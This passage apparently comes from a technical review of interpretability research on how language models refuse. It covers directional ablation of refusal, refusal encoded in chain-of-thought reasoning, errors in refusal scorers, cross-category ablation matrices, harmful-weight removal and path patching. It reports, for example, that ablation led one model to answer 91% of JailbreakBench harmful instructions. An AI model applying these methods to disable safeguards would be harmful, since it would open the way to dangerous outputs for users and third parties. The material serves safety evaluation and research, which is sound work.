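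Refusal was harder to remove from GPT-OSS-20B. The best single direction turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers. Another stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the model incoherent, which a scorer who looked only for refusals would have counted as a success. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* examines the larger GPT-OSS-120B and distinguishes directions for harmfulness, for whether the prompt and the reasoning fit together, and for refusal. The refusal direction separated the two kinds of prompt best but was unreliable for changing the model's behaviour.

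Reports conflict on whether removing one direction disables refusal in Qwen3-14B. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, found no loss of refusals after removing one direction. (Abliteration is an informal name for directional ablation of refusal.) *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports harmful answers to 91% of JailbreakBench instructions after a similar removal. One researcher has posted experiments in which the larger Qwen3 models kept refusing until several directions were removed, but the write-up is informal and the grading was done by other language models. The 91% result rules out the general claim that removing one direction cannot disable refusal in this model. Where removing one direction failed, the experimenters may only have chosen a less suitable direction.

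### Refusal in written reasoning

GPT-OSS and Qwen3 are reasoning models, which write a *chain of thought* before the final answer. Later words depend on earlier ones, so a decision to refuse can remain in the text even after ablation removes it from the activations. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tests this in four open models. Holding the chain of thought fixed made the final decision to refuse or comply much more predictable. In distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, small differences in the first sentence could determine whether the model refused.

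Yang, Meier and colleagues (*Beyond a Single Direction*, 2026) separated the two contributions in a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 100 JailbreakBench instructions that the intact model always refused. They weakened refusal by subtracting a refusal direction from the activations, and varied how they treated the chain of thought.

| Activations | Chain of thought | Instructions answered |
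|---|---|---|
| Intact | Original | 0% |
| Refusal direction subtracted | Original | 39% |
| Refusal direction subtracted | None | 70% |
| Intact | Taken from a run with the direction subtracted | 48% |
| Refusal direction subtracted | Newly written under the same change | 94% |

These conditions match the terms of mediation analysis, with the chain of thought as the mediator. Changing the activations while the reasoning stays the same gives a natural direct effect of 39 points. Changing only the reasoning gives a natural indirect effect of 48. The total effect is 94, which is 7 points more than the sum of the two. A researcher who reused the original reasoning would have measured less than half of the total effect.

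The 70% figure without any reasoning suggests that the original chain of thought helped restore refusal. But the figures come from one model, and the effect of the subtraction varied between layers; 39% was the highest figure with the original reasoning. The classifier used to identify refusals also made mistakes.

Removing all of refusal from a reasoning model requires removing its expression in the chain of thought too. The experimenter should therefore let the model write new reasoning after the ablation. Otherwise, the old reasoning will still contain the decision to refuse that the test was supposed to remove.

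### Comparing versions of a model

A different approach is to compare versions of a model with and without safety training. This can capture protective effects that don't depend on a refusal direction, such as gaps in the model's knowledge. It requires two models that differ only in safety, which are hard to obtain.

Agnihotri and colleagues used six checkpoints (saved versions) of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Other researchers had trained these checkpoints with different safety measures in the training data. One checkpoint used unfiltered text, and another used only text that classifiers rated safe. Further checkpoints added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary material, tags that marked harmful content, and example refusals. Agnihotri and colleagues also included four ordinary open models for comparison. They tested each of the ten models on 50 harmful and 50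 harmless prompts, both intact and with a direction removed, for a total of 20 systems.

| Training data | Refusal of harmful prompts after the ablation |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Fell |
| Safe text only | Fell |
| Safe text and rewritten passages | Fell sharply from the highest starting level |
| Safe text, rewritten passages and tags | Remained high, with a small change |
| Safe text, rewritten passages and refusals | Fell less |
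| All of these together | Remained high, with the smallest change |

The checkpoint trained only on safe text and rewritten passages refused more harmful prompts than any other before the ablation, but it lost many of those refusals afterwards. Evaluators therefore can't use the intact model's refusal rate to predict how well its refusals will survive ablation. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of training data spreads the safety signal over more of the model's activity, so removing a single direction does less damage.

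This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Before looking for the direction, the researchers centred the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separately, each on its own average. That step removes the difference between the two averages, which Arditi and colleagues use as the refusal direction. The ablated direction may therefore have captured refusal well in some checkpoints and only partly in others. This may also explain the unchanged result for Qwen3-14B.

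The paper also calls training on refusals alone the most fragile approach, although none of its six checkpoints had refusals as the only safety ingredient. With 50 harmful prompts per system, an observed refusal rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Differences between the middle rows of the table could be smaller than that.

Ordinary chat models present a larger problem. Their developers add safety during *post-training*, the stages after a model has learned to predict text. The same stages teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. If the later version produces less harm than the earlier one, safety training is only one possible reason. Or the earlier version may be the one that produces less harm, because it can't follow the request.

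Reblitz-Richardson traced some of these changes in OLMo-3. The first stage of post-training rotated the model's directions for moral content by about 40 degrees, and later stages left them there. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a similarity of only 0.155 to its closest counterpart in the earlier model. The model before post-training therefore differs from the chat model in more than refusal, and a researcher who copies activations from one to the other changes more than the safety mechanism.

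Even switching between two post-training methods can introduce other differences. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares several methods, one of which trains models on answers with written reasoning. A Gemma model trained this way wrote out its reasoning for both harmful and harmless prompts. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers turned thinking mode on for this method and off for the other two. Given how much the chain of thought contributed in Yang and colleagues' experiment, a difference in refusal between such versions could come from the reasoning format.

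An evaluator can reduce the ambiguity by using both approaches. For example, a model's harm rate might be 2% when intact, 60% after directional ablation and 85% in a helpful-only version of the same model. The 25-point gap between the last two could have several explanations. If the ablated model still refuses many requests, the ablation was incomplete. If it answers them but leaves out the dangerous details, safety training may have changed the content of its answers as well as its willingness to answer. If it does worse than the helpful-only model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, the two models differ in ability and part of the gap is unrelated to safety.

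### Refusals and harmful answers

Coverage is defined in terms of harmful output, but many ablation experiments count refusals. In the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, the judge was told to consider only whether the model refused, and any attempt to fulfil the request, however partial, counted as a non-refusal. This matters especially for the checkpoint trained only on safe text, whose refusals fell after the ablation but which had seen less harmful material in training and may have had less to reveal. Filtering, like unlearning, is meant to limit what a model knows, and a refusal score doesn't measure whether it succeeded.

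Counting refusals is prone to error. The simplest method searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry". When Yang and colleagues checked this method against human labels for 50 answers to harmful instructions, it correctly identified every answer that complied but only 36% of the refusals. A safety classifier correctly identified 88% of the answers that complied and 84% of the refusals.

Such errors change the measured effect in a predictable way if they are equally common before and after the ablation. Let *s* be the share of real refusals that the scorer recognises and *f* the share of compliant answers that it wrongly labels as refusals. If R is the true refusal rate, the scorer reports sR + f(1 − R). The measured drop is therefore

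(s − f) × (R_on − R_off)

The phrase search has an *s* − *f* of 0.36, so if an ablation cut refusal from 100% to zero, the search would measure a drop of only 36 points. It would also count 64% of the intact model's responses as compliance. The safety classifier, with an *s* of 0.84 and an *f* of 0.12, would measure a drop of 72 points.

But a phrase search may well make different errors before and after ablation. In Khindkar and Povarova's experiment, switching off features replaced some formal refusals with evasions. A phrase search would miss these and count them as compliance, making the ablation look more effective than it was. It can also overcount refusals, as Agnihotri and colleagues found when their phrase rule flagged standard disclaimers in harmless answers. Language models weren't always better judges. GPT-5's judgments had a correlation of about 0.98 with the human labels, but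 GPT-OSS's had a negative correlation.

An altered model may avoid the usual refusal phrases and still write only safe content. Arditi and colleagues therefore scored answers to harmful requests twice, once for refusal phrases and once with a classifier for unsafe content. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) also uses a safety classifier for harmful prompts and, for the same reason, calls this stricter than phrase matching. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) uses a judge to sort answers into refusals, full responses and non-responses.

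Suppose an intact model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and gives usable harmful answers to the other 5. After the ablation, it refuses 10, gives usable harmful answers to 55 and produces vague or garbled text for the remaining 35. Refusals have fallen by 85 percentage points, but usable harmful answers have risen by only 50. A test of coverage should use the rise in harmful answers, which the fall in refusals helps to explain.

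*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* examines WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and finds that models refuse less when they have to answer with a letter. An evaluator who used only that format might find few refusals in the intact model and little change after removing the refusal direction. The model could still rely on refusal to withhold the same information when asked an open-ended question.

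## Testing refusal one harm category at a time

A model may refuse malware requests and hate speech requests through the same internal mechanism or through different ones. To find out, a researcher can use requests from one category to find the part of the model responsible for refusal, remove that part, and count refusals in every category. Repeating this for each category gives a *cross-category matrix*, with a row for each category used to find a part and a column for each category tested.

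### Reading the matrix

Let R(B) be the intact model's refusal rate on category B, and R_A(B) the rate after the researcher removes the part found from category A. The entry in row A and column B is

M(A, B) = R(B) − R_A(B)

If the researcher scores harmful output instead of refusals, the entry is the rise in the harm rate. Diagonal entries, where A and B are the same category, require fresh requests, because the part might fit only the wording of the requests used to find it.

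The table gives invented results for two categories, in percentage points.

| Pattern | Malware part removed: fall in malware / hate-speech refusals | Hate-speech part removed: fall in malware / hate-speech refusals | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rows | 80 / 78 | 79 / 81 | Both categories depend on one shared part |
| Strong diagonal | 80 / 3 | 4 / 81 | Each category has its own part |
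| Mixed | 80 / 40 | 10 / 81 | The categories share some of the mechanism |

Uniform rows also appear when the removal damages the model in general, so the researcher has to compare it with removing random parts of the same size and check performance on ordinary tasks. They also appear when the categories overlap. For example, a request for malware that steals personal data belongs under both malware and privacy. A strong diagonal may mean only that the researcher found a representation of the topic, rather than a mechanism for refusing it.

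If every entry in a row is near zero, including the diagonal one, the removal failed. The row then gives no evidence about whether the categories share a mechanism, even though its off-diagonal entries look the same as they would if the mechanism were separate.

The matrix must also include the intact model's refusal rate for each category. If the intact model refuses only 20% of fraud requests, no entry in the fraud column can exceed 20 points, however much refusal depends on the ablated part.

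Khindkar and Povarova's experiment with harmful and self-reference requests, described earlier, gives a two-by-two matrix. Refusals fell by 45 and 65 points on the diagonal and by 0 and 5 points off it. On the second measure, a language model's grade for compliance from 0 to 5, this pattern holds only in the harm row. The diagonal entry is a rise of 0.85 for harm (95% interval 0.30 to 1.50) and 0.20 for self-reference, with an interval that includes zero.

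The pattern also depends on which layer the researchers intervene on. Those figures come from layer 20, but at layer 31, removing harm features raised compliance almost as much on self-reference requests (by 0.65) as on harmful requests (by 0.75). Khindkar and Povarova consider whether the model has two separate refusal circuits or two detectors that feed one shared refusal stage. They favour separate circuits because the two sets of features take effect at different depths. But a shared late stage would also produce the result at layer 31, and the prompt sets are too small to tell which explanation is right.

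They also added the harm direction to self-reference requests. The model still refused more than 80% of them, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was between 1.13 and 2.16. Part of the difference between the two categories inside the model is therefore how it words a refusal.

### Eleven types of refusal

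Joad and colleagues compared 11 types of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. Six types concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that the model can't properly answer because they are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. The eleventh type comes from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless lookalikes. For each type, the researchers computed a refusal direction from 32 requests that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

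The similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 mentioned earlier are typical for Gemma, but some pairs fell well outside that range. The directions for hate speech and crime had a similarity of 0.917, while those for incomplete requests and XSTest were almost perpendicular, at −0.062. Small samples don't explain the spread, since directions computed from different samples of the same type had average similarities of at least 0.95. Topic doesn't fully explain it either. The researchers sorted the requests into 18 subjects, and every refusal type covered many of them.

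The directions seem to depend partly on which collection the prompts come from. Two safety directions, one from CoCoNot and one from WildGuardMix, have a similarity of 0.663. The CoCoNot safety direction is slightly more similar (0.692) to the CoCoNot direction for requests beyond the model's abilities. A researcher who compared only one direction per category could attribute differences to the category that come partly from the collection.

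Similarity implies something definite about ablation, at least at the layer where it takes place. If a signal lies entirely along direction *b*, and the researcher removes direction *a*, the share of the signal left along *b* is

1 − cos²(a, b)

Removing a direction leaves 75% of the signal at a similarity of 0.5 but only 16% at 0.917. By this reasoning, removing the direction for one type of refusal should have little effect on most other types, but removing the hate-speech direction should nearly eliminate refusals of crime requests.

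#### Removing the safety direction

Joad and colleagues removed one safety-derived direction and tested each type on 47 requests. The table gives the share that each model still refused.

| Type of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Unqualified advice | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 11% | 15% | 2% |
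| Safety (CoCoNot) | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| XSTest | 4% | 30% | 6% |
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| No determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |

Only the Gemma column compares an ablated model with its intact version. Joad and colleagues selected requests that the intact Gemma refused, then reused them for the other two models, which may not have refused all of them even before ablation. Gemma's results support a division between safety refusals and the rest, since 34 to 45% of the other refusals remained after ablation. The division is less clear in Llama, which still refused 43% of CoCoNot's safety requests but only 11% of incomplete ones. With 47 requests, 45% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

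This is one row of a cross-category matrix. For the other rows, the researchers removed each type's direction in turn and tested the effect on a common pool of more than 200 refused requests. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions left most refusals in place, and ten of them changed fewer than 5%. The paper takes this as a sign that individual directions transfer poorly. But removing the hate-speech direction changed only one refusal in the whole pool, so it failed on hate speech too. Rows that are near zero even on the diagonal, where a direction is tested on its own type, can't show that the types have separate mechanisms. They also contradict the geometric prediction. The hate-speech direction's 0.917 similarity to the crime direction should have made crime requests vulnerable to its removal, but they were barely affected.

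#### Directions from mixed requests

A direction computed from several types together did much better, which Joad and colleagues present as evidence of a shared core. In their main results, they report that a simple mixture, with equal numbers of requests from all 11 types, removed 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. In their detailed results, however, those figures come from other, more selective recipes, and the simple mixture averaged 35.0%, 37.9% and 45.8% over five random draws.

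| Model | Simple mixture: safety and policy refusals removed | Simple mixture: other refusals removed | Best direction: safety and policy refusals removed | Best direction: other refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 36.7% | 31.4% | 92.4% | 75.7% |
| Llama | 30.0% | 52.4% | 78.9% | 52.2% |
| Gemma | 57.4% | 16.2% | 96.9% | 40.6% |

Here the safety and policy group includes XSTest. In Llama and Gemma, the best direction came from a mixture restricted to short questions that the model clearly refused. In Qwen, the best direction came from WildGuardMix safety requests alone, yet it also removed three-quarters of the refusals unrelated to safety. Another direction from WildGuardMix removed only 12.5% of all Qwen's refusals. Which 32 requests were used therefore mattered more than whether they came from one type or eleven.

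A single direction can affect all types of refusal, which is evidence that they share a component. Negative results call for caution, because a different sample from the same category might have produced strong effects where the first produced none. In Gemma, even the best direction left almost 60% of the non-safety refusals intact, so sharing is far from complete there.

The reverse test, adding a direction instead of removing it, supports a shared mechanism. Each of the 11 directions, added at full strength, made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob for refusal. In Qwen, however, the direction from incomplete requests had almost no effect. Near-total refusal at full strength also hides differences between directions. At about a third of that strength, the refusal rate for harmless requests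 ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction.

Directions that differ in angle but each produce refusal would also fit the kind of concept cone that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Joad and colleagues looked for the common component with sparse autoencoders. For each type, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384 at a given layer, whose activity best separated refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. They report that 878 to 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. That can't be right, because some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787 features, depending on the layer, and any feature on all 11 lists must also be shared by every pair. The lists still overlap heavily. However, ten of the 11 used the same pool of harmless requests for comparison, so a feature that is rare in that pool is more likely to appear on all ten.

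### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Using different harmless requests for each type avoids that problem. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched requests. One request might ask for the phone number of a nonexistent person, which the model should decline because it can't know the answer. Another might ask for a real private individual's number, which the model should decline for privacy. Each is paired with a harmless request that has nearly the same wording and that the model should answer. The researchers tested three chat models and a further-trained version of each.

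The directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusal had similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Son and colleagues then split each direction into a common part and a part specific to its type. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, out of a total of 1, and they conclude that most of each direction is shared. But these lengths follow from the similarities alone. For two directions of length 1 with similarity *c*, the part that lies along the line midway between them has length

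√((1 + c) / 2)

Directions with a similarity of 0.70 have a common part of 0.92, and a similarity of 0.79 gives 0.95. Even perpendicular directions, which have a similarity of zero, would have a common part of 0.71. The high figures therefore follow from the similarities and are not additional evidence.

A further test used simple classifiers trained on the models' activations. Classifiers trained to tell safety refusals from their harmless counterparts were 80 to 86% accurate on the knowledge requests. Those trained on the knowledge requests were 58 to 63% accurate on the safety requests, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. This resembles the mixed pattern in the invented table, where one category's part affects both categories and the other's affects mainly its own. Some of the asymmetry arises because the knowledge requests are easier to classify. In Llama, classifiers trained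 and tested on the same type were 95% accurate for knowledge and 82% for safety. Compared with those figures, accuracy was 10 points lower on knowledge requests when the classifier was trained on safety, and 23 points lower on safety requests when it was trained on knowledge. The 13-point difference between these drops is half the original gap.

Son and colleagues interpret their results as "commit-then-specify", in which early layers commit the model to refusing and later layers specify the reason. That would explain how shared directions can have a strong effect on refusal while the wording still differs, as Khindkar and Povarova measured. However, a classifier can only show that information is present in the activations, so ablation is needed to show that the model uses it.

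How the researchers chose their requests affects how likely separate mechanisms look in the two studies. Both studies include Gemma-2-9B-IT. Joad and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.3 between the WildGuardMix safety direction and the direction for requests with no determinate answer, while Son and colleagues found 0.71 between safety and lack of knowledge. The categories aren't identical, and Son and colleagues' figure comes from the layer with the strongest agreement. Still, matching the wording of the requests removes one reason, unrelated to refusal, for the directions to differ.

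A developer might want to remove *over-refusal*, in which a model declines a harmless request that looks harmful, without weakening real protection, so it would be useful to know whether the two have different mechanisms. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on tasks such as translating a sentence about violence or judging its sentiment. Refusals of harmful instructions shared one direction, and removing it lowered the refusal rate from 68% to 20%. The directions for over-refusal varied from task to task, and their average had a similarity of only 0.41 to the harmful-refusal direction. Removing the shared direction reduced over-refusal less than it reduced refusals of harmful instructions.

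### Weights that write harmful answers

A cross-category matrix can also describe the ability that a safeguard is supposed to block. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines whether different kinds of harmful answer depend on the same weights. The paper is another version of the weight-removal study described earlier, and it tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

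Their method scores each weight by its contribution to a harmful answer. The loss for a request and its answer is

L = −log p(answer | request)

which falls as the model becomes more likely to write that answer. The score of a weight W is

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

where the derivative measures how the loss responds to a small change in W. Setting W to zero changes the loss by approximately −I(W). If W is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.2, the score is −0.1, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1. The most negative scores thus mark the weights that do most to produce the answer.

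The researchers averaged these scores over 412 harmful requests, with answers from a version of each model whose refusal they had disabled. They then scored every weight on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and spared those that mattered most for ordinary work. With S_harm(q) for the top q% of weights on the harmful answers and S_ordinary(p) for the top p% on the ordinary ones, the weights to remove are

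S(p, q) = S_harm(q) \ S_ordinary(p)

where the backslash means "except those in". The result was about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the parameters. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.0005% is 40,000 weights.

A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have written the answer, so the tests used several known ways to bypass refusal. A classifier graded each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail. Removing the selected weights greatly lowered these scores, while removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network left the scores unchanged.

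#### The transfer matrix

For the matrix, the researchers used five categories: malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violation and adult content. To test transfer from malware to privacy, for example, they selected weights using only malware requests that didn't involve privacy, and tested them on privacy requests that didn't involve malware. They checked the separation by hand and left out a pair of categories if fewer than 50 requests remained for selecting the weights. In all three models, removing the weights selected using any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the others.

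The rows are uniform, and the precautions against overlap make a shared mechanism the most likely explanation. The weights for different harm categories also overlapped more with each other than with the weights for answering trivia questions. When Orgad and colleagues tried the same procedure on factual knowledge, they couldn't remove it without also reducing harmful output, so not every ability can be removed on its own.

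Results on harmless requests close to a harmful topic are worth reporting separately. After the removal, Llama refused 70% of ordinary questions about financial advice, up from 2%, a change that standard benchmarks barely detected. The Qwen models still answered nearly all such questions but often apologised first.

An effect that is uniform across harm categories can still vary across other kinds of route. In one test, the researchers preceded the real request with a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. With 256 such exchanges, the removal cut harm scores by more than 90% in both Qwen models but by only 44% in Llama, from 0.425 to 0.239. A matrix with columns only for topics would not have shown this difference.

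#### When the shared weights appear

Orgad and colleagues repeated the removal on checkpoints from successive stages of training OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The table shows the largest reduction in harm score they achieved while losing at most 10 percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions. In every test they supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, and for the last column they also disabled refusal.

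| Stage of training | Harm reduction, refusal left in place | Harm reduction, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | Not tested |
| Training on longer texts | 77.6% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 98.0% | 94.1% |
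| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, much of the apparent success of removing the weights came from making the model refuse more. The reduction in harm fell by more than half when the model could not refuse. From preference optimisation onwards, removing the weights worked almost as well without refusal. The researchers conclude that safety training first teaches the model to refuse and later concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in fewer weights.

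The sequence of checkpoints doesn't show that preference optimisation is the cause, because each checkpoint has also had all the earlier training. The researchers say a more controlled experiment is necessary. Qwen2.5-14B complicates the account, since the removal produced a 97.2% reduction while leaving refusal in place even before instruction training. That model already refused many requests, which the researchers suggest reflects safety-related examples in its pretraining data.

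The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, so the removed weights don't hold that knowledge. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of the models' ability to write harmful answers, though a judge model rated these answers as less useful than those of unaltered models after the same fine-tuning. Some had the layout of a real answer but no usable detail. Orgad and colleagues claim that the weights are necessary for harmful answers, not sufficient. A low harm score after the removal shows that the model depended on these weights in its current state, and the restored ability shows that it could learn to write harmful answers with little or no help from them.

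The same researchers found that refusal is concentrated in a small block of layers. Removing refusal-related weights from only five to seven consecutive layers, or 11 to 16% of the model, had as much effect as removing them throughout. No similarly small block accounted for the ability to write harmful answers. However, they scored the five harm categories together in this test, so they could have missed a category that relied on other layers.

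### From shared refusal to coverage

The evidence for a shared mechanism is strongest among categories of harm. In Gemma, one direction accounted for all 47 refusals in each of three categories: crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics. Most of the evidence for separate mechanisms comes from comparing harmful requests with incomplete questions, questions about the model itself and other low-risk requests, so an evaluator concerned with harm can give those differences less weight. Llama's remaining refusals of CoCoNot safety requests are still a reason not to assume that one direction covers every harm category. The models also had at most 32 billion parameters, and Joad and colleagues explicitly make no claim about models with 70 billion or more, where the types of refusal might be more independent.

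A whole-mechanism ablation is more informative if harm categories share a refusal mechanism. If removing one part ends refusals in six categories, an evaluator has some reason to expect the same in a seventh, and the harm rate with the mechanism off is more likely to reflect what the model can do. If each category had its own part, removing a direction found from malware requests might leave refusals of hate speech in place, making the ablation incomplete.

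But a shared refusal step is a bottleneck like the input classifier discussed earlier, and it can stop only the requests that trigger it. Suppose malware requests trigger it 99% of the time and fraud requests 40% of the time. Removing the step eliminates every refusal in both categories, so the ablation looks equally successful for both, even though the intact model did not refuse most of the fraud requests.

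The way researchers select requests makes this hard to see. In their removal tests, Joad and colleagues kept requests that a model had refused. Son and colleagues kept a set of four only if all six models refused both requests that called for refusal, and Khindkar and Povarova's intact model refused every request in both of their categories. Such selection makes sense for studying how refusal works, because a model must refuse a request before researchers can test whether removing the mechanism stops the refusal. But it excludes requests that the intact model answers, which matter most for coverage.

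Maskey and colleagues found that one direction accounted for most refusals of harmful instructions, across several kinds of task. But the intact model complied with 32% of the harmful instructions, and a matrix built from its refusals would omit that 32%.

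## Cutting internal paths one at a time

The category experiments removed a direction, a group of features or a set of weights, along with everything that relied on it. A narrower experiment cuts only the connection between two components. Researchers can use this to trace how a signal gets from the words of a request to a refusal, and to separate a component's role in refusal from its other functions.

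### Nodes, edges and paths

Miller and colleagues distinguish three targets for ablation. A *node* is a component, such as an attention head or an MLP, and removing it changes what every later component receives. An *edge* is the connection from one component to another, so cutting it affects only the receiving component directly. A *path* is a chain of edges from input to output.

Consider an invented model with three relevant components. Head A picks out the topic of a harmful request. Component B reads A's output and triggers refusal. Component C reads it too, because it needs the topic to write a relevant answer. When B is active, it also sends C a signal that makes answers vaguer. Three paths start at A:

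A → B → output

A → C → output

A → B → C → output

The model refuses 90% of harmful requests when B receives A's signal and 10% when B doesn't. C's answers are usable 80% of the time if C has the topic and 20% if it doesn't, and B's signal halves whichever rate applies. The harm rate is the share of requests answered times the share of answers that are usable.

| Removed | Requests refused | Answers usable | Harm rate |
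|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 40% | 4% |
| Node A | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Edge A → B | 10% | 80% | 72% |
| Edge A → C | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| Path A → B → output | 10% | 40% | 36% |
| Path A → B → C → output | 90% | 80% | 8% |

Removing node A raises the harm rate by only 14 points, because it disables refusal but also leaves C without a topic. An evaluator might conclude that A does little for safety. Cutting the edge from A to B raises the rate by 68 points, which is much closer to A's real contribution. That figure combines the effects of refusal and vaguer wording, which only the path cuts separate. Those cuts raise the rate by 32 and 4 points, which don't add up to 68, for the reason given earlier for path-specific effects.

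Real models contain shared components of this kind. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) removed single attention heads from circuits in GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters. Removing one head cut performance by 33% on continuing a series of numerals, 34% on number words and 73% on months.

Cutting a path requires path patching, because B has to send one value to the output and a different value to C. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) uses a version with the following steps for one connection.

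1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an alternative prompt, and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's activation from the alternative prompt, while holding the other attention heads at their original values. Store what the receiver now computes.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the stored value, and measure the output.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the idea to claims about any set of paths. In the steps above, the MLPs recompute their outputs, so a signal that travels from the sender through an MLP to the receiver counts as part of the connection. This matters for refusal because MLPs appear to contribute much of the computation behind it.

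### Choices that change the answer

Suppose a head's activation is 5 on a harmful prompt, 3 on a matched neutral prompt and 4 on average over both kinds. Setting the harmful prompt's activation to zero changes it by 5, setting it to the neutral value changes it by 2, and setting it to the average changes it by 1. Setting it to zero also removes information the two prompts share, such as that both ask for instructions, and can put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. Using the neutral value or the average removes only what varies between prompts.

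Miller and colleagues showed that whether an edge counts as necessary can depend on what replaces its activation. They used tiny transformers whose algorithms were known because other researchers had compiled them into the weights. In one model, an edge carried only the position of each token. Swapping in the activation from another prompt changed nothing, since the positions were the same, but replacing it with zeros destroyed the information, so the edge was necessary only under the second method. Three search algorithms that had seemed to make mistakes gave perfect answers once the answer key was based on the same kind of replacement they used.

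A *circuit* is the set of components and connections in a model that carry out a task. Its *faithfulness* is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything else. Miller and colleagues tested this measure on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "After Ana and Ben sat down, Ben passed the salt to" with "Ana". The score is the ablated model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the full model's preference. The circuit's discoverers had reported a score of 87%.

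| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use values from other prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only outside the circuit's chosen positions | Lower |
| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

Some combinations gave more than 100%, which means the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Others gave less than 0%, which means the circuit preferred the wrong name. The choice in the last row of the table, whether to average before or after dividing, can also change the result. If the full model's preference is 10 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 8 and 3, dividing the averages gives 100%, while averaging the two percentages gives 190%. No two of the seven earlier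 studies that Miller and colleagues compared had used the same method.

Token position also matters for refusal. If a researcher replaces an activation only at the harmful word, later positions may still hold information that attention has already copied from that word.

A researcher can also ablate a set of edges in the intact model, or keep only those edges and ablate the rest. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) did both with 3,000 edges selected from 260,956 candidates. The intact model refused 93.8% of 64 harmful prompts. When only the selected edges kept their original values, it refused 95.3%, so those edges were enough to produce refusal. When those edges were ablated, it still refused 20.3%, or 13 prompts, so other connections could also produce some refusals. *SafeEvo* (2026) zeroed the outputs of whole components in refusal circuits, which left refusal rates of at most 0.63%.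 As with node A, zeroing a whole component also removes anything else it does.

A test that keeps only one path needs a precise definition of what is kept. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) kept one encoder head at a time in a small transformer, ablated the others, and measured how much of a later head's behaviour survived. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared keeping only the selected edges with keeping every outgoing edge of those edges' source components. Keeping every outgoing edge raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

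### From detection heads to refusal heads

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, traced one connection within refusal in six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as a request for instructions to make a bomb and the same request with "model" in place of "bomb". *Detection heads* are the attention heads that attend more to the differing word when it is harmful. *Refusal heads* are the attention heads whose output during the response points along a refusal direction.

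Chu and colleagues first zeroed up to 5% of the attention heads, starting with the strongest detection heads. The refusal heads' contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply, while zeroing equal numbers of random heads had little effect. Zeroing MLP neurons aligned with refusal reduced the contribution even more. The comparison with random heads somewhat favors the detection heads, because they are mostly in early and middle layers, while random heads can come from late layers, where they have fewer later components to influence.

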